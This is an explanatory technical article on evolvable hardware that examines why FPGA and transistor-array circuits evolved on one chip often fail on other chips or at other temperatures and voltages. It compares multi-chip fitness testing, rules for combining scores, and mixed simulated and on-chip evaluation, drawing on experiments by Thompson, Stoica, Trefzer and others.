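# Methods for making evolved hardware work across chips and operating conditions

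## Why a circuit evolved on one chip may fail on another

Evolvable hardware is the use of evolutionary algorithms to design or adjust electronic circuits. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one, and makes new candidates by copying the better ones with small random changes. It requires only a way to build and measure each candidate, not a theory of how a good circuit works. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, date the field to 1993, when Hugo de Garis and Tetsuya Higuchi set out the idea.

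Much of the work uses a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip of logic cells. A file of bits sets the cells' functions and connections, and loading a new file creates a new circuit within seconds. But a circuit with a perfect score on the chip where the algorithm tested it often does worse on another chip of the same model, or in a warmer room, and sometimes it doesn't work at all.

### From a string of bits to a working circuit

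*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Adrian Thompson, 1997) describes the first experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm wrote an FPGA's configuration directly, and its procedure is a good guide to the general method. The chip, a Xilinx XC6216, had 64 by 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours. Thompson gave the algorithm a 10 by 10 corner. Eighteen bits set each cell's logic function and the signals it passed to its neighbours, so 1,800 bits described a whole circuit. Such a string, which encodes a candidate circuit and which the algorithm changes, is called the genotype. No string could damage this particular chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

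The run began with 50 random strings. For each one, a desktop computer reset the chip and loaded the 1,800 bits, and the corner of the chip became whatever circuit the string encoded. The circuit then received ten half-second bursts of a square wave in random order, five at 1 kHz and five at 10 kHz. An analogue integrator added up the output voltage during each burst. The circuit's score, its fitness, was proportional to

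| k₁ × (sum of the 1 kHz readings) − k₂ × (sum of the 10 kHz readings) |

where k₁ and k₂ are two nearly equal constants, which Thompson chose so that a plain wire from input to output would score zero. A circuit did well if its output sat at one voltage for one tone and at a different voltage for the other. An earlier scoring rule had looked only at whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, and evolution under that rule failed. Selection needs small improvements to show up in the score.

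To form the next generation, the algorithm copied the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, so that the best string had on average twice as many offspring as the middle one. With probability 0.7 it spliced two parents together at a random point. It also made random changes, or mutations, averaging 2.7 per string, before the new generation was tested.

Intrinsic evolution, used here, tests every candidate on real hardware, while extrinsic evolution tests candidates in a simulator. *On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* notes that most studies in the field rely on simulators, although in many cases the effect of a configuration can be determined only on a real device in its real surroundings. Simulators leave out some physical effects, so a circuit evolved in simulation may fail on a real chip. Hardware tests include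 all of these effects, so a candidate's score also depends on the peculiarities of the individual chip used.

### The tone discriminator

Thompson wanted a circuit that would hold its output at 5 volts for one of the two tones and at 0 volts for the other. This is trivial for a circuit with a clock, which can count ticks between one edge of the wave and the next, but Thompson supplied no clock and no components outside the chip. The chip's cells respond within a few nanoseconds, and many people thought it impossible for them to distinguish a period of 1 millisecond from one of 0.1 millisecond.

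After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope. The circuit did not use its gates as ordinary logic. A gate is a small group of transistors with very high amplification. Designers can safely treat every voltage as a zero or a one and ignore the exact delays because they follow rules, chiefly that signals must settle before a clock tick lets anything act on them. Thompson imposed no such rules, and the timing had to come from the continuous electrical behaviour of the silicon. He saw at once that this might tie the circuit to the piece of silicon it had evolved on.

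He tested this by loading the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been the best lost about 7 percent of its fitness, but another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of a perfect score, and 100 further generations restored perfect performance. When he moved the new population back to the old region, the current best circuit again did worse and another member worked perfectly. The 7 percent loss was modest, but the chip, power supply and room had not changed. The circuit's performance also degraded on a second XC6216 that had not been used during evolution.

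Temperature had a more orderly effect. The chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31.2 °C during evolution, and the final circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. At 31.2 °C, its output was steadily high for frequencies above 4.5 kHz, steadily low below 1.6 kHz, and switched rapidly in between, so the 1 kHz and 10 kHz test tones were both well outside the transition. The transition moved to higher frequencies as the chip warmed and to lower ones as it cooled. At 43.0 °C, with a 60-watt light bulb next to the chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop to 0 volts for a small part of the time. At 23.5 °C, with the laboratory windows open on a cool evening, the output for the 1 kHz tone began to pulse up to 5 volts.

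Thompson did not find this surprising, because the circuit had no time reference except the natural behaviour of its components, and resistance, capacitance and delay all change with temperature. The transition moved up in frequency, which is a little odd, because one would expect it to move down if heat had simply slowed every gate. Something other than ordinary gate delay probably set the timing, perhaps the slow charging or discharging of a stray capacitance. Engineers cannot set a tolerance on the quantity responsible until they identify it.

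### The same failure on other chips

*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999), from Bell Labs, reported a similar result for a different task. Its algorithm evolved FPGA circuits that oscillated near a chosen frequency, but the frequencies depended on the temperature and on the particular piece of silicon.

Such experiments became hard to do when Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series and FPGA makers stopped publishing what the bits in their configuration files meant. They became possible again after outsiders reverse-engineered the format for a cheap modern FPGA, the Lattice iCE40, and presented the result in 2015. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes repeating Thompson's experiment by evolving a tone discriminator on an iCE40.

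To study portability on the iCE40, Whitley and colleagues first measured how much the chips themselves differed. They hand-designed a ring oscillator, a loop of logic blocks in which each block triggers the next, so its frequency depends on the total delay around the loop. They loaded the same file onto four boards at a room temperature of 20 °C. All four oscillated, at 9.365, 9.503, 9.538 and 9.912 MHz. The fastest was just under 6 percent faster than the slowest.

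Next they evolved an oscillator on one board, scoring each circuit higher the closer its pulses per second came to a target, and loaded the best result onto three other boards. On two of them it gave no measurable output. On the third it oscillated at about 30 kHz (± 5 kHz), completely different from its frequency on the original board. Heating the original board's chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to 0 volts, and normal behaviour returned as the chip cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit produced its usual output only after warming up for several minutes.

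This was a single evolved circuit, so the result does not show what fraction of evolved circuits would fail in this way. It also did not work very well on its original chip, where its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz from the target. Still, the comparison with the hand-made ring oscillator suggests that chip variation large enough to shift that design's frequency by only a few percent was enough to stop the evolved circuit from oscillating.

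### Where the variation comes from

A gate changes its output when its input crosses a certain voltage, the switching threshold. Its delay is the time its transistors take to charge the next wire, and the inputs attached to it, to that voltage. The threshold and the delay both depend on how much current a transistor carries at a given voltage. *Exceeding Conservative Limits* (Papadimitriou, Chatzidimitriou and colleagues, 2020) reports that manufacturing produces transistors with slightly different lengths and oxide thicknesses, which shifts the voltage at which they turn on. These differences are fixed once the chip leaves the factory, but supply voltage and temperature cause further changes during use, and the transistors also age.

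A higher supply voltage drives more current and shortens the delay. Heat slows a transistor by making its charge carriers less mobile, but also speeds it up by lowering its turn-on voltage. At the low supply voltages of modern chips, either effect can be larger. In *NonSense*, Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026) spread 79 delay sensors across one FPGA, set each to read about half of its scale at room temperature, and varied the temperature between 0 and 80 °C. As the chip warmed, some places became faster and others slower, and the same happened as it cooled. The routing of each sensor accounts for some of the pattern, so the pattern does not reflect the silicon alone. But an evolved circuit has its own routing too, and its parts can drift in opposite directions as the temperature rises, which a single temperature correction would not fix.

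The same group aged a second FPGA for 535 hours at 85 °C and 20 percent above its rated voltage. A ring oscillator on the chip slowed by about 2.6 percent, while a delay sensor's reading fell by 44 percent.

Ordinary digital products tolerate these variations because their makers build in a margin. A chip's supply voltage is well above what a typical specimen needs. In the FPGA memories that Papadimitriou and colleagues surveyed, experimenters could lower it by 39 percent on average before the first errors appeared. Below that level, two boards of the same model had 254 and 60 faults per megabit, each at the lowest voltage at which it still responded. For graphics processors, the survey attributes about 0.07 volts of the margin to manufacturing differences, 0.02 volts to temperature and 0.1 volts to noise on the supply, so a steady supply may matter more than a steady temperature, at least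 on those chips. The margin protects the reading of zeros and ones, but not the exact delay of a cell or the shape of a waveform, and an evolved circuit without a clock can depend on either.

Manufacturing differences between chips affect the output of some circuits more than others. *A Novel FPGA Delay Structure to Improve Ease of Implementation* (Imam, Javaid and Munir, 2026) tested one configuration on 17 boards of the same model. The circuit races a signal down two nearly equal paths and derives its output from which one arrives first, combining four such races for each bit. It is meant to give every chip a fingerprint, and any two boards disagreed on an average of 48.49 percent of their bits, close to the 50 percent expected by chance. In another mode, the two paths take deliberately different routes through the chip. Boards with the same routes then disagreed on only 2.11 percent of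 their bits, because the designed difference between the paths usually outweighed the manufacturing differences.

A portable circuit's behaviour must depend on differences too large for variations in manufacturing, temperature or supply voltage to reverse. A fitness test on a single chip does not select for this.

### Fitness under a condition

It helps to write fitness as f(c, e), the score of circuit c under operating condition e. The condition includes everything outside the configuration file that can affect the score:

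- the individual chip, with its manufacturing differences, its age and any faults
- the position of the circuit on the chip
- the temperature and the supply voltage
- the load, meaning whatever the output has to drive
- the surroundings, where Whitley and colleagues mention humidity and nearby FM radio stations as examples from earlier experiments.

Some parts of e are easy to overlook, such as the oscilloscope that Thompson kept connected to the output pin throughout his experiment.

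Evolution on one chip searches for the circuit c that maximises f(c, e₀), where e₀ is the condition on the bench. The values of f(c, e) under other conditions do not affect selection. A circuit that scores 1.00 at e₀ and fails under every other condition therefore ranks above one that scores 0.99 at e₀ and works under all of them. Evolution will not necessarily produce a fragile circuit, but selection at e₀ alone does not penalise fragility.

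In practice e₀ is never exactly a single point. The temperature of Thompson's chip varied over about ten degrees during the run, and the final circuit worked across that whole range and began to fail outside it. This is only one circuit, and part of its tolerance came from the wide gap between the two tones, but the result is what we would expect if candidates become robust to the conditions they are tested under. Thompson drew that conclusion and proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and supply voltages.

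A circuit's operational envelope, E, is the range of conditions over which it has to work. Achieving good values of f across E can mean quite different things, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

One aim is a single fixed circuit with an acceptable f(c, e) for every e in E. A manufacturer could then load the same file into every chip and never adjust it afterwards. This is the hardest aim for a search to meet, because one c has to work even on the worst chip at the highest temperature. It may also rule out circuits that would be excellent on a single chip.

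Another approach is to change the circuit when conditions change, so that it only has to work under the present ones. Tech Briefs describes a proposal for space electronics at temperatures below −220 °C or above 470 °C, in which evolution restarts when heat or cold has degraded a circuit. The same approach can work around a broken component where there is no spare, though *On the Practicality of Intrinsic Reconfiguration As a Fault Recovery Method* warns that reconfiguration does not always restore full function. The system must detect that it has degraded, have test signals available, and tolerate an interruption that may last hours. At Thompson's five seconds per test and 50 circuits per generation, the 100 generations that repaired his circuit at its new position come to about seven hours.

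A designer can also give each chip its own fixed setting, usually a small adjustment to a common design. Imam and colleagues had to do this even for their fingerprint circuit, because almost every board needed different tuning values before its output had a balanced mix of zeros and ones. A per-chip setting can compensate for the parts of e that stay constant after manufacture, but the circuit needs some other way to tolerate changes in temperature and supply voltage, and the setting can go out of date. In the 535-hour ageing test by Cetin and colleagues, the ring oscillator was slowest at the end, but more than three quarters of the slowdown came in the first 100 hours. Under that kind of stress, a setting made on a fresh chip would become less accurate quickly at first and then more slowly.

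## Testing each candidate on several chips, temperatures and voltages

One way to avoid evolving circuits that work on only one chip is to score every candidate under several conditions and breed from those that do well in all of them. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*, Thompson (1998) tried this on his tone discriminator, using five FPGAs instead of one.

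Gordon and Bentley's survey *Evolving Hardware* describes two ways to get circuits that work outside the conditions they were tested in. A designer who knows what portable circuits look like can restrict evolution to those. Otherwise, evolution has to learn from examples what makes a circuit portable, much as a machine-learning system learns a rule from training data. In Thompson's experiment, the examples were operating conditions.

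### The five-chip experiment

Thompson first listed seven parameters that changed the performance of his existing circuit when he varied them: temperature, power supply, variations in fabrication, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output and the circuit's position on the FPGA. Packaging, the case around the silicon, affects how quickly heat escapes and adds a little capacitance at the pins. The limits he set for these parameters defined the operational envelope.

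Testing across chips, temperatures and voltages leaves out age, which would be fairly easy to add. In the chip that Cetin and colleagues aged, most of the slowing happened early, so keeping a chip in an oven at raised voltage for a few days should age it enough to be useful for testing.

Next, Thompson set up five FPGAs and kept them at the limits of the envelope. He called the apparatus the Evolvatron, and Whitley and colleagues describe it as an artificial environment that exposed candidate circuits to controlled pressures during evolution. Keeping each chip under its own fixed conditions and moving the circuits between chips makes sense because a circuit loads in seconds, but a chip can take minutes to settle at a new temperature.

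He started the five-chip run from the final population of the one-chip run instead of from random strings. This avoids having to search for a random circuit that scores above zero. Whitley and colleagues found that a random circuit on an iCE40 very probably scores zero, often because nothing connects to the output pin, and they usually had to try a few dozen before one scored. A random circuit that scores on five chips at once would be even rarer.

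The disadvantage is that the new run starts with the tone discriminator's old, unidentified timing mechanism, which small mutations may adjust but never replace with a steadier one. Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, later provided a clock that evolving circuits could use instead.

Gordon and Bentley report that a level of robustness evolved in "four out of five cases", but they do not define a case. If the cases were the five chips, the final circuit failed on a chip used in its own fitness test, and the figure is no evidence of how the circuit would perform on other chips. If they were five separate evolutionary runs, the method usually worked. Because there were also five chips, it is risky to read the figure as a general success rate. Gordon and Bentley conclude that the method was sufficient to promote good generalisation on this family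 of FPGAs, but it was tested on only one task, and there was no guarantee that a circuit would work everywhere inside the envelope.

That last caveat matters because testing at the limits assumes that a circuit which works at both ends of a range also works in the middle. This was reasonable for the tone discriminator's response to temperature, because its transition frequency rose with heat and fell with cold. The assumption could fail for a circuit without a clock. Suppose such a circuit works whenever the delays of two paths differ and fails when they are equal. If warming lengthens one delay and shortens the other, the circuit could pass at 0 °C and 80 °C but fail at 40 °C.

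A test under ordinary room conditions would catch some of these failures. It would also help preserve performance under those conditions, since evolving circuits can lose an ability quite quickly once the fitness test no longer measures it. Gordon and Bentley describe experiments in which Stoica and colleagues re-evolved circuits at extreme temperatures. After 200 generations, a population of 50 circuits often did worse under standard conditions, where the circuits had previously worked perfectly.

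### Turning several scores into one

Selection has to rank the candidates, so the algorithm must combine the scores f(c, e₁), …, f(c, eₙ) into a single number F(c). Four simple rules are:

| Rule | F(c) |
|---|---|
| Mean | (1/n) × Σ f(c, eᵢ) |
| Weighted sum | Σ wᵢ f(c, eᵢ), with weights wᵢ that add up to 1 |
| Minimum | the smallest of the f(c, eᵢ) |
| Random condition | f(c, eᵢ) for one i drawn at random |

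These rules can favour different circuits. Here are three made-up circuits, each tested under four conditions, with condition 1 being the original chip on the bench:

| Circuit | Condition 1 | Condition 2 | Condition 3 | Condition 4 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.585 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.765 | 0.75 |

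A test under condition 1 alone selects A, the mean selects B and the minimum selects C.

Whether B or C is the better circuit depends on what condition 3 is. If it is a poor specimen of the chip, the manufacturer could test for such chips at the factory and discard them, and B would beat C on all the remaining chips. If it is a cold morning, every customer will encounter it, and a score of 0.50 may mean that the product doesn't work. This suggests taking each chip's minimum score over temperatures and voltages, then averaging those minimums over the chips, at least where the manufacturer can afford to discard a few chips.

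A weighted sum can express intermediate preferences. If condition 3 has weight w and the other three share the rest equally, B scores 0.90 − 0.40w and C scores 0.77 − 0.02w. B beats C under equal weights (w = 0.25), but C overtakes B once w exceeds about 0.34. For A to win, condition 1 would need about 78 percent of the weight. However, a weighted sum lets good scores under some conditions compensate for failure under another.

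Using the minimum score prevents good results on some chips from making up for failure on another, but it distinguishes poorly between candidates early in a run. A circuit that scores 0.9 on three chips and zero on a fourth gets the same score as one that scores zero on all four. Selection can also shift from one weakness to another. Gordon and Bentley describe an experiment in which Thompson evolved a robot controller and aimed to test each candidate only with the memory fault that harmed its performance most. The initial controllers tolerated most faults, then lost some of that tolerance while evolution concentrated on the worst one. Controllers that tolerated any single fault eventually appeared. Using the mean until scores are reasonable under every condition, then switching to the minimum, could reduce both problems.

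The mean has a different weakness if the score for each chip rises too steeply near the target. Whitley and colleagues scored their oscillators as 1 divided by the difference between the target and measured frequencies. A circuit that misses the target by 1 Hz on one chip and by 1,000 Hz on four others would have a mean score of about 0.20. A circuit that misses by 10 Hz on all five chips would score only 0.10, although it is far more portable. Averaging the errors instead would rank the second circuit higher, as would using the minimum score.

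Testing each candidate under one random condition takes much less testing. Over many tests, a circuit's average score approaches its mean across conditions, but a single score depends heavily on luck. If A, B and C each draw one of the four conditions independently, B comes top with probability 9/16 and C with probability 3/16. A comes top with probability 4/16, even though it is poor under three of the four conditions.

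A candidate that scores 0.99 by luck is unlikely to keep that score if the algorithm retests it in every generation. But many algorithms copy the best circuit into the next generation unchanged, and if the algorithm also keeps the old score, the lucky 0.99 could last indefinitely. Testing all the candidates in a generation under the same random condition makes their comparison fairer, but the whole population can then adapt to that condition and perform worse under the others.

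Changing the tests in this way has had mixed results. Gordon and Bentley report that Miller and Thomson tried to evolve small multipliers using a new random subset of the possible inputs in each generation. They found no general solutions, which suggested that evolution retained little from the earlier cases. Stoica and colleagues had more success when they evolved transistor-level logic gates in simulation and tested different candidates in the population with different voltages, temperatures and manufacturing models. When they ran all the tests on the final circuits, only some were robust.

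### How long the tests take

With one board, the total test time is

Whitley and colleagues report that uploading one configuration to an iCE40 board takes about 3.5 seconds on average, and they call this delay by far the most limiting obstacle in their experiments. One of their runs evolved 50 circuits for 100 generations. For a run of that size, uploads alone take 50 × 100 × 3.5 = 17,500 seconds, or 4.9 hours, under one condition. Repeating these uploads for five conditions would take 24.3 hours on one board.

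If five boards work at the same time, each under its own condition, the total goes back to 4.9 hours:

| Conditions | Boards working at once | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4.9 hours |
| 5 | 1 | 24.3 hours |
| 5 | 5 | 4.9 hours |
| 128 | 1 | 25.9 days |
| 128 | 5 | 5.3 days |

The 128 conditions are all the combinations of seven parameters with a low and a high setting for each.

Measurement adds to these times. Counting an oscillator's pulses for one second raises the 4.9 hours to 6.25 hours. With 3.5-second uploads, Thompson's original 5,000-generation run would take about 25 days under one condition, or about four months under five conditions on one board. Continuing from an already evolved population can take much less time if the additional run is short.

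Using a single board would also mean waiting for each temperature change. If the algorithm changed the temperature five times per generation and each change took five minutes, 100 generations would add about 42 hours. And tests on a single board can't measure how a circuit behaves on a different chip.

Whitley and colleagues list the inability to run tests in parallel on identical boards among their difficulties, presumably because boards of the same model give the same circuit different scores. Testing one candidate on one board and its rival on another would then be unfair. The saving in the table should still apply when every candidate runs on every board, because all candidates are then tested on the same chips and the differences between boards become a useful part of the test.

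Faster reconfiguration also leaves more time to test each candidate on several chips. *Using evolutionary computation to optimize task performance of unclocked, recurrent Boolean circuits* (2024) describes evolution on a PYNQ-Z1, a cheap hobbyist board with a Xilinx FPGA. The method changes only the contents of lookup tables, the small memories that define each cell's logic function. Without reconfigurable lookup tables, each change required compiling a new configuration file, which took hours to days. The circuits have no clock and contain feedback loops, which is a good reason to test them on more than one chip.

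The equipment for a modern version of the five-chip experiment is inexpensive. BitstreamEvolution, a software platform for evolving circuits on iCE40 boards, installs the necessary tools and sets up the boards' USB programmer. However, recent iCE40 experiments have returned to Thompson's earlier work instead of the five-chip experiment. Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator on one of their four boards and used the other three only to test the finished circuit, so its failure to transfer is not evidence against evolving on several boards. Evolving on all four in parallel need not have taken much longer than evolving on one.

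### Whether a few conditions are enough

Even with parallel boards, testing the full operational envelope is impractical. Gordon and Bentley accept that training under every conceivable operating environment is unrealistic in most cases. Two settings for each of Thompson's seven parameters give 128 combinations, and five chips can represent at most five of them. Three settings give 2,187 combinations, and the uploads for a run of 50 circuits over 100 generations would take about 443 days on one board.

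But a search may not need all the combinations. Many failures may come from one bad setting, or from two that are bad together, such as high temperature with low voltage. Software testers often use pairwise testing, which chooses a small set of tests so that every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For seven parameters with two settings each, six tests are enough, and six boards could run them in parallel in the same 4.9 hours. Pairwise testing could miss a failure that needs three particular settings at once, and evolution might find circuits with exactly that weakness. The final circuit therefore still needs tests under other combinations.

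How well a small set of test conditions works also depends on how much the conditions have in common. Gordon and Bentley report that Imamura, Foster and Krings argued that evolution can succeed with fewer test inputs when the data contain a lot of redundancy, and that multipliers are difficult because each input carries an equal amount of relevant information. The same reasoning probably applies to operating conditions. Neighbouring temperatures are likely to be redundant, because a circuit that works at 60 °C will usually work at 59 °C, but two chips may differ in many unrelated ways. With a limited budget, buying another chip is therefore probably better than testing another temperature on the same one.

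The algorithm can also skip tests that cannot affect the ranking. Suppose it uses the minimum rule and only has to determine whether A or B can beat C's score of 0.75. It can reject A after condition 2, where A scores 0.40, and B after condition 3, where B scores 0.50. That takes five tests instead of eight. The saving is largest when the hardest condition comes first, but it disappears if all the boards test the same candidate simultaneously.

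Another option for a very wide temperature range, described in Tech Briefs, is to evolve several circuits and use each over a small part of the range. Each search is easier because no single circuit has to work at both extremes. Total test time falls only if these easier searches finish sooner. With the same population and number of generations, five searches with one condition each require as many tests as one search with five conditions. The product must also measure its own temperature and switch circuits at the right moment. The method does not help with differences between chips.

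Differences between chips are the hardest part of the envelope to control, because an experimenter can set a temperature or a voltage but has to accept whatever chips the factory made. If five chips are picked at random from a large stock, the chance that at least one is among the slowest 5 percent is only about 23 percent. A hand-made ring oscillator offers an easy way to choose chips more deliberately. Whitley and colleagues compared four boards this way, and the same comparison on a larger batch would identify the slowest and fastest boards for use in evolution. However, chips also differ in ways other than speed, and an evolved circuit may depend on one of those.

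## Combining simulated and on-chip tests

Another way to stop a circuit from depending on one chip is to test it in a simulator as well. A simulator calculates voltages and currents from equations for typical transistors, so a circuit that depends on the chip's peculiarities should score badly there. Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen proposed this method at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *Mixtrinsic Evolution* (2000), named for its mix of intrinsic (on-chip) and extrinsic (simulated) tests.

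### Failures in both directions

The same laboratory had compared the two kinds of test a year earlier in *Evolutionary experiments with a fine-grained reconfigurable architecture*. Stoica, Keymeulen and colleagues built a field-programmable transistor array (FPTA), a chip on which programmable switches connect individual transistors. It had 8 transistors and 24 switches, so 24 bits described a circuit. The goal was to evolve a circuit whose output current rises and then falls along a bell-shaped curve as the input voltage increases. They scored candidates in SPICE, a standard circuit simulator, in some runs and on the chip in others.

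Both the simulated and the on-chip runs found circuits that worked in the setting where they had evolved. Some simulated runs rediscovered a human design. But the other simulated solutions that the group tried did not work on the chip, and the solutions from the chip did not produce a bell curve in SPICE. The group checked only a few circuits.

The switches probably explain much of this. An open switch on the chip still leaks a little current, and a closed one has a resistance of tens of ohms. Human designers can usually ignore both effects, but some of the evolved circuits had transistors with floating gates, meaning that only open switches connected the transistor's control terminal to anything else. Leakage then sets the voltage on that terminal, so a small error in the simulated leakage can change what the whole circuit does. The SPICE model represented each switch as a simple resistor,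 although the real switches are made of transistors.

Stoica, Zebulum and Keymeulen wanted circuits that worked both in the simulator and on the chip, because a circuit that fails on the chip is useless as it stands. Engineers can still use a circuit that works only on the chip, but they cannot use the simulator to predict its behaviour at untested temperatures or voltages.

### Causes of the mismatch

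Some of the causes Stoica and colleagues list are in the model. Its builders may have simplified the transistor equations to make SPICE run faster, or they may lack the manufacturer's data on how the chip was made. Temperature or radiation may also have changed the chip since they measured it, and the chip can keep changing after a test as stored charge slowly drains away.

The simulator can fail even when the model is good. SPICE solves its equations by successive approximation, which never converges for some circuits. A person can often help by adjusting the starting values, but this is impractical for thousands of candidates. SPICE also requires the initial charge in the circuit, and for a floating gate there may be no way to determine it.

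Other causes lie in the measurements on the chip. Charge left by one candidate can affect the next, so a candidate's score may depend on the order of the tests. Some circuits with floating gates did well in the rapid tests during evolution but worse when tested alone. The measuring equipment also loads the circuit, and signal delays, transients and sampling errors can alter the recorded output.

A good score on the chip can therefore be an artefact of the test. *Evolution of Transistor Circuits* (Trefzer, 2006), a thesis on a different FPTA at Heidelberg, suggests that selection removes most circuits that depend on leftover charge, since their behaviour is unstable. Repeating the tests in a different order would help remove these circuits. A simulated test also helps, because one simulated candidate leaves no charge behind for the next.

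### The two forms of the algorithm

In the combined form, the algorithm tests every candidate once on the chip and once in the simulator, then averages the two scores. In the complementary form, it tests each candidate once per generation, on the chip with probability P and otherwise in the simulator. It ranks all the candidates together, regardless of where it tested them.

| Form | Tests per candidate | Fitness |
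|---|---|---|
| Combined | One on the chip and one in the simulator | (f_chip + f_sim) / 2 |
| Complementary | One | f_chip with probability P, otherwise f_sim |

Suppose a circuit relies on leakage that the simulator leaves out, and scores 0.95 on the chip but 0.10 in the simulator. Its combined score is the average, 0.525, so it ranks below a circuit that scores 0.70 in both. The same happens to a circuit that works only because of an error in the simulator. The circuits that survive depend on effects present in both the chip and the simulator.

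The complementary form takes longer to remove the leaky circuit, which can score 0.95 in one generation by luck. But its offspring inherit the same weakness, and each is again assigned at random to the simulator or the chip. With P = 0.5, the chance that a lineage avoids the simulator for ten generations is about 1 in 1,000. This requires the algorithm to retest any circuit it copies unchanged.

The complementary form can save a lot of time because on-chip tests run much faster than simulations. For the bell-curve task, Stoica and colleagues estimated that a run would take about 5 seconds on the chip and about 20 minutes in simulation on a supercomputer. Simulation would therefore take up almost all the time in a mixed run, and setting P to 0.9 would cut the number of simulations to a tenth of what the combined form needs.

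A high P weakens the selection, though. At P = 0.9, a line of descent has a 35 percent chance of avoiding the simulator for ten generations. The leaky circuit's expected score also rises to 0.865, which is better than the 0.70 of the circuit that works in both. The method allows P to change during a run, so a run could start with a high P to find working circuits quickly and lower it later.

### The AND-gate experiment

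Stoica and colleagues tested both forms by evolving an AND gate, whose output should be high only when both inputs are high. They used one cell of their FPTA, the same arrangement of 8 transistors and 24 switches. Each run had 30 candidates and lasted 30 generations.

| Method | Runs | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | About 20 | Of two top circuits, one worked on the chip and the other did not |
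| Chip only | About 20 | The circuit shown did not work in the simulator |
| Combined | 5 | Similar output in both |
| Complementary, P = 0.5 | 5 | Similar output in both |

In the simulator-only case, the circuit that failed on the chip had the higher simulated fitness. The fitness function rewarded a higher voltage for a logical 1, and this circuit had gone further towards that than the one that worked. In the mixed runs, the six best circuits of the last generation responded similarly in simulation and on the chip.

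The experiment is small, and it is hard to tell how much the mixing contributed. The paper does not report how many of the circuits from the roughly 40 unmixed runs failed to transfer. If half of circuits transfer without mixing, the chance of ten successes in ten mixed runs would be about 1 in 1,000 if mixing had no effect, and the result would be convincing. If 80 percent transfer without mixing, the chance would be about 11 percent. Counting the six best circuits from each run as separate successes would not help much, because circuits in the same final population are usually closely related. The paper also gives no numerical threshold for what counts as a similar response.

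Simulation alone sometimes works. *Taking evolutionary circuit design from experimentation to implementation*, by Stoica, Zebulum and colleagues, describes a small logic circuit that the same laboratory evolved entirely in a simplified simulator and then had manufactured. Measurements on the finished chip agreed well with the simulation. As one precaution, the laboratory connected the circuit's inputs only to the control terminals of transistors, which rules out some unusual ways of using the transistors.

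### How an average can hide a failure

An AND gate shows the weakness of the combined score. Its output should be low for three of the four input combinations, so a dead circuit with its output stuck at 0 volts is right three times out of four. Trefzer, Langeheine and colleagues noticed this problem in their experiments and changed their fitness function to give large errors more weight (*New Genetic Operators to Facilitate Understanding of Evolved Transistor Circuits*).

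Suppose instead that a 5-volt AND gate's score is 1 minus its average voltage error divided by 5. Circuit X works perfectly on the chip, but its output is stuck at 0 volts in the simulator. Circuit Y is off by 0.75 volts for every input combination in both tests, so it outputs 0.75 volts for a low and 4.25 volts for a high. Y is a working gate by the usual standard for 5-volt logic, which Trefzer gives as at most 0.8 volts for a low and at least 2 volts for a high.

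| Circuit | On the chip | In the simulator | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.75 |
| Y | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The mean selects X, which does not work at all in the simulator, while the minimum selects Y. The complementary form has the same problem whenever P is above 0.4, because X then has the higher expected score. It also cannot take a minimum within one generation, because each candidate has only one score. The combined form with the minimum is therefore safer, at least once candidates score reasonably well in both tests.

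Neither rule compares the simulated and measured outputs directly, so a circuit could score 0.85 in both tests while making its errors on different inputs. If the purpose is to analyse the circuit in the simulator afterwards, it would make sense to subtract a penalty from the score for the voltage difference between the two outputs.

### Agreement with a simulator and agreement between chips

Stoica and colleagues expected a circuit that works both in simulation and on a chip to be more likely to work on other chips too. They did not test this, and the evidence from Heidelberg suggests that agreement between simulation and chip is only loosely related to agreement between chips.

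Trefzer and colleagues tried to make circuits for the Heidelberg FPTA, which has 256 transistor cells, easier to simulate by changing the mutations instead of the fitness test. When their algorithm adds or removes a connection, it keeps changing neighbouring connections until there are no unconnected terminals. The resulting logic gates used about a quarter as many transistors as those from an ordinary algorithm, with similar accuracy, but about 30 percent of them still did not work at all in SPICE.

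Trefzer's thesis repeated the comparison with 50 runs for each of six kinds of logic gate. About 50 to 70 percent of the best circuits failed in simulation, but each kind of gate had at least one good circuit that performed equally well on the chip and in the simulator. Trefzer then loaded the best circuit from every run onto two other FPTAs. The logic gates, including those that had failed in simulation, performed equally well on all three chips. Comparators, circuits that show which of two voltages is higher, did slightly worse on the other two chips, where their error increased by about 0.15 to 0.25 volts.

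A simulated test would therefore have rejected more than half of these gates, even though they worked on all three chips. Whatever the simulator left out was apparently much the same on each chip. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's bell-curve circuits also failed in SPICE but worked on other chips from the same production lot.

This contrasts sharply with the results for the tone discriminator and the iCE40 oscillator, and the difference in tasks probably explains much of it. Trefzer let each gate's output settle for at least 1.1 microseconds before measuring it, so exact delays mattered much less than they do for an oscillator. The tests also used only three chips and did not vary the temperature or supply voltage.

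The opposite error, accepting a circuit that fails on other chips, is also possible. A circuit may need two transistors to match closely, as they do in the simulator and happen to do on the chip used for evolution. It would pass both tests but could fail on a chip where they differ. Adding a second chip to the fitness test, or simulating manufacturing variation, would address this more directly than adding one simulation of a typical chip.

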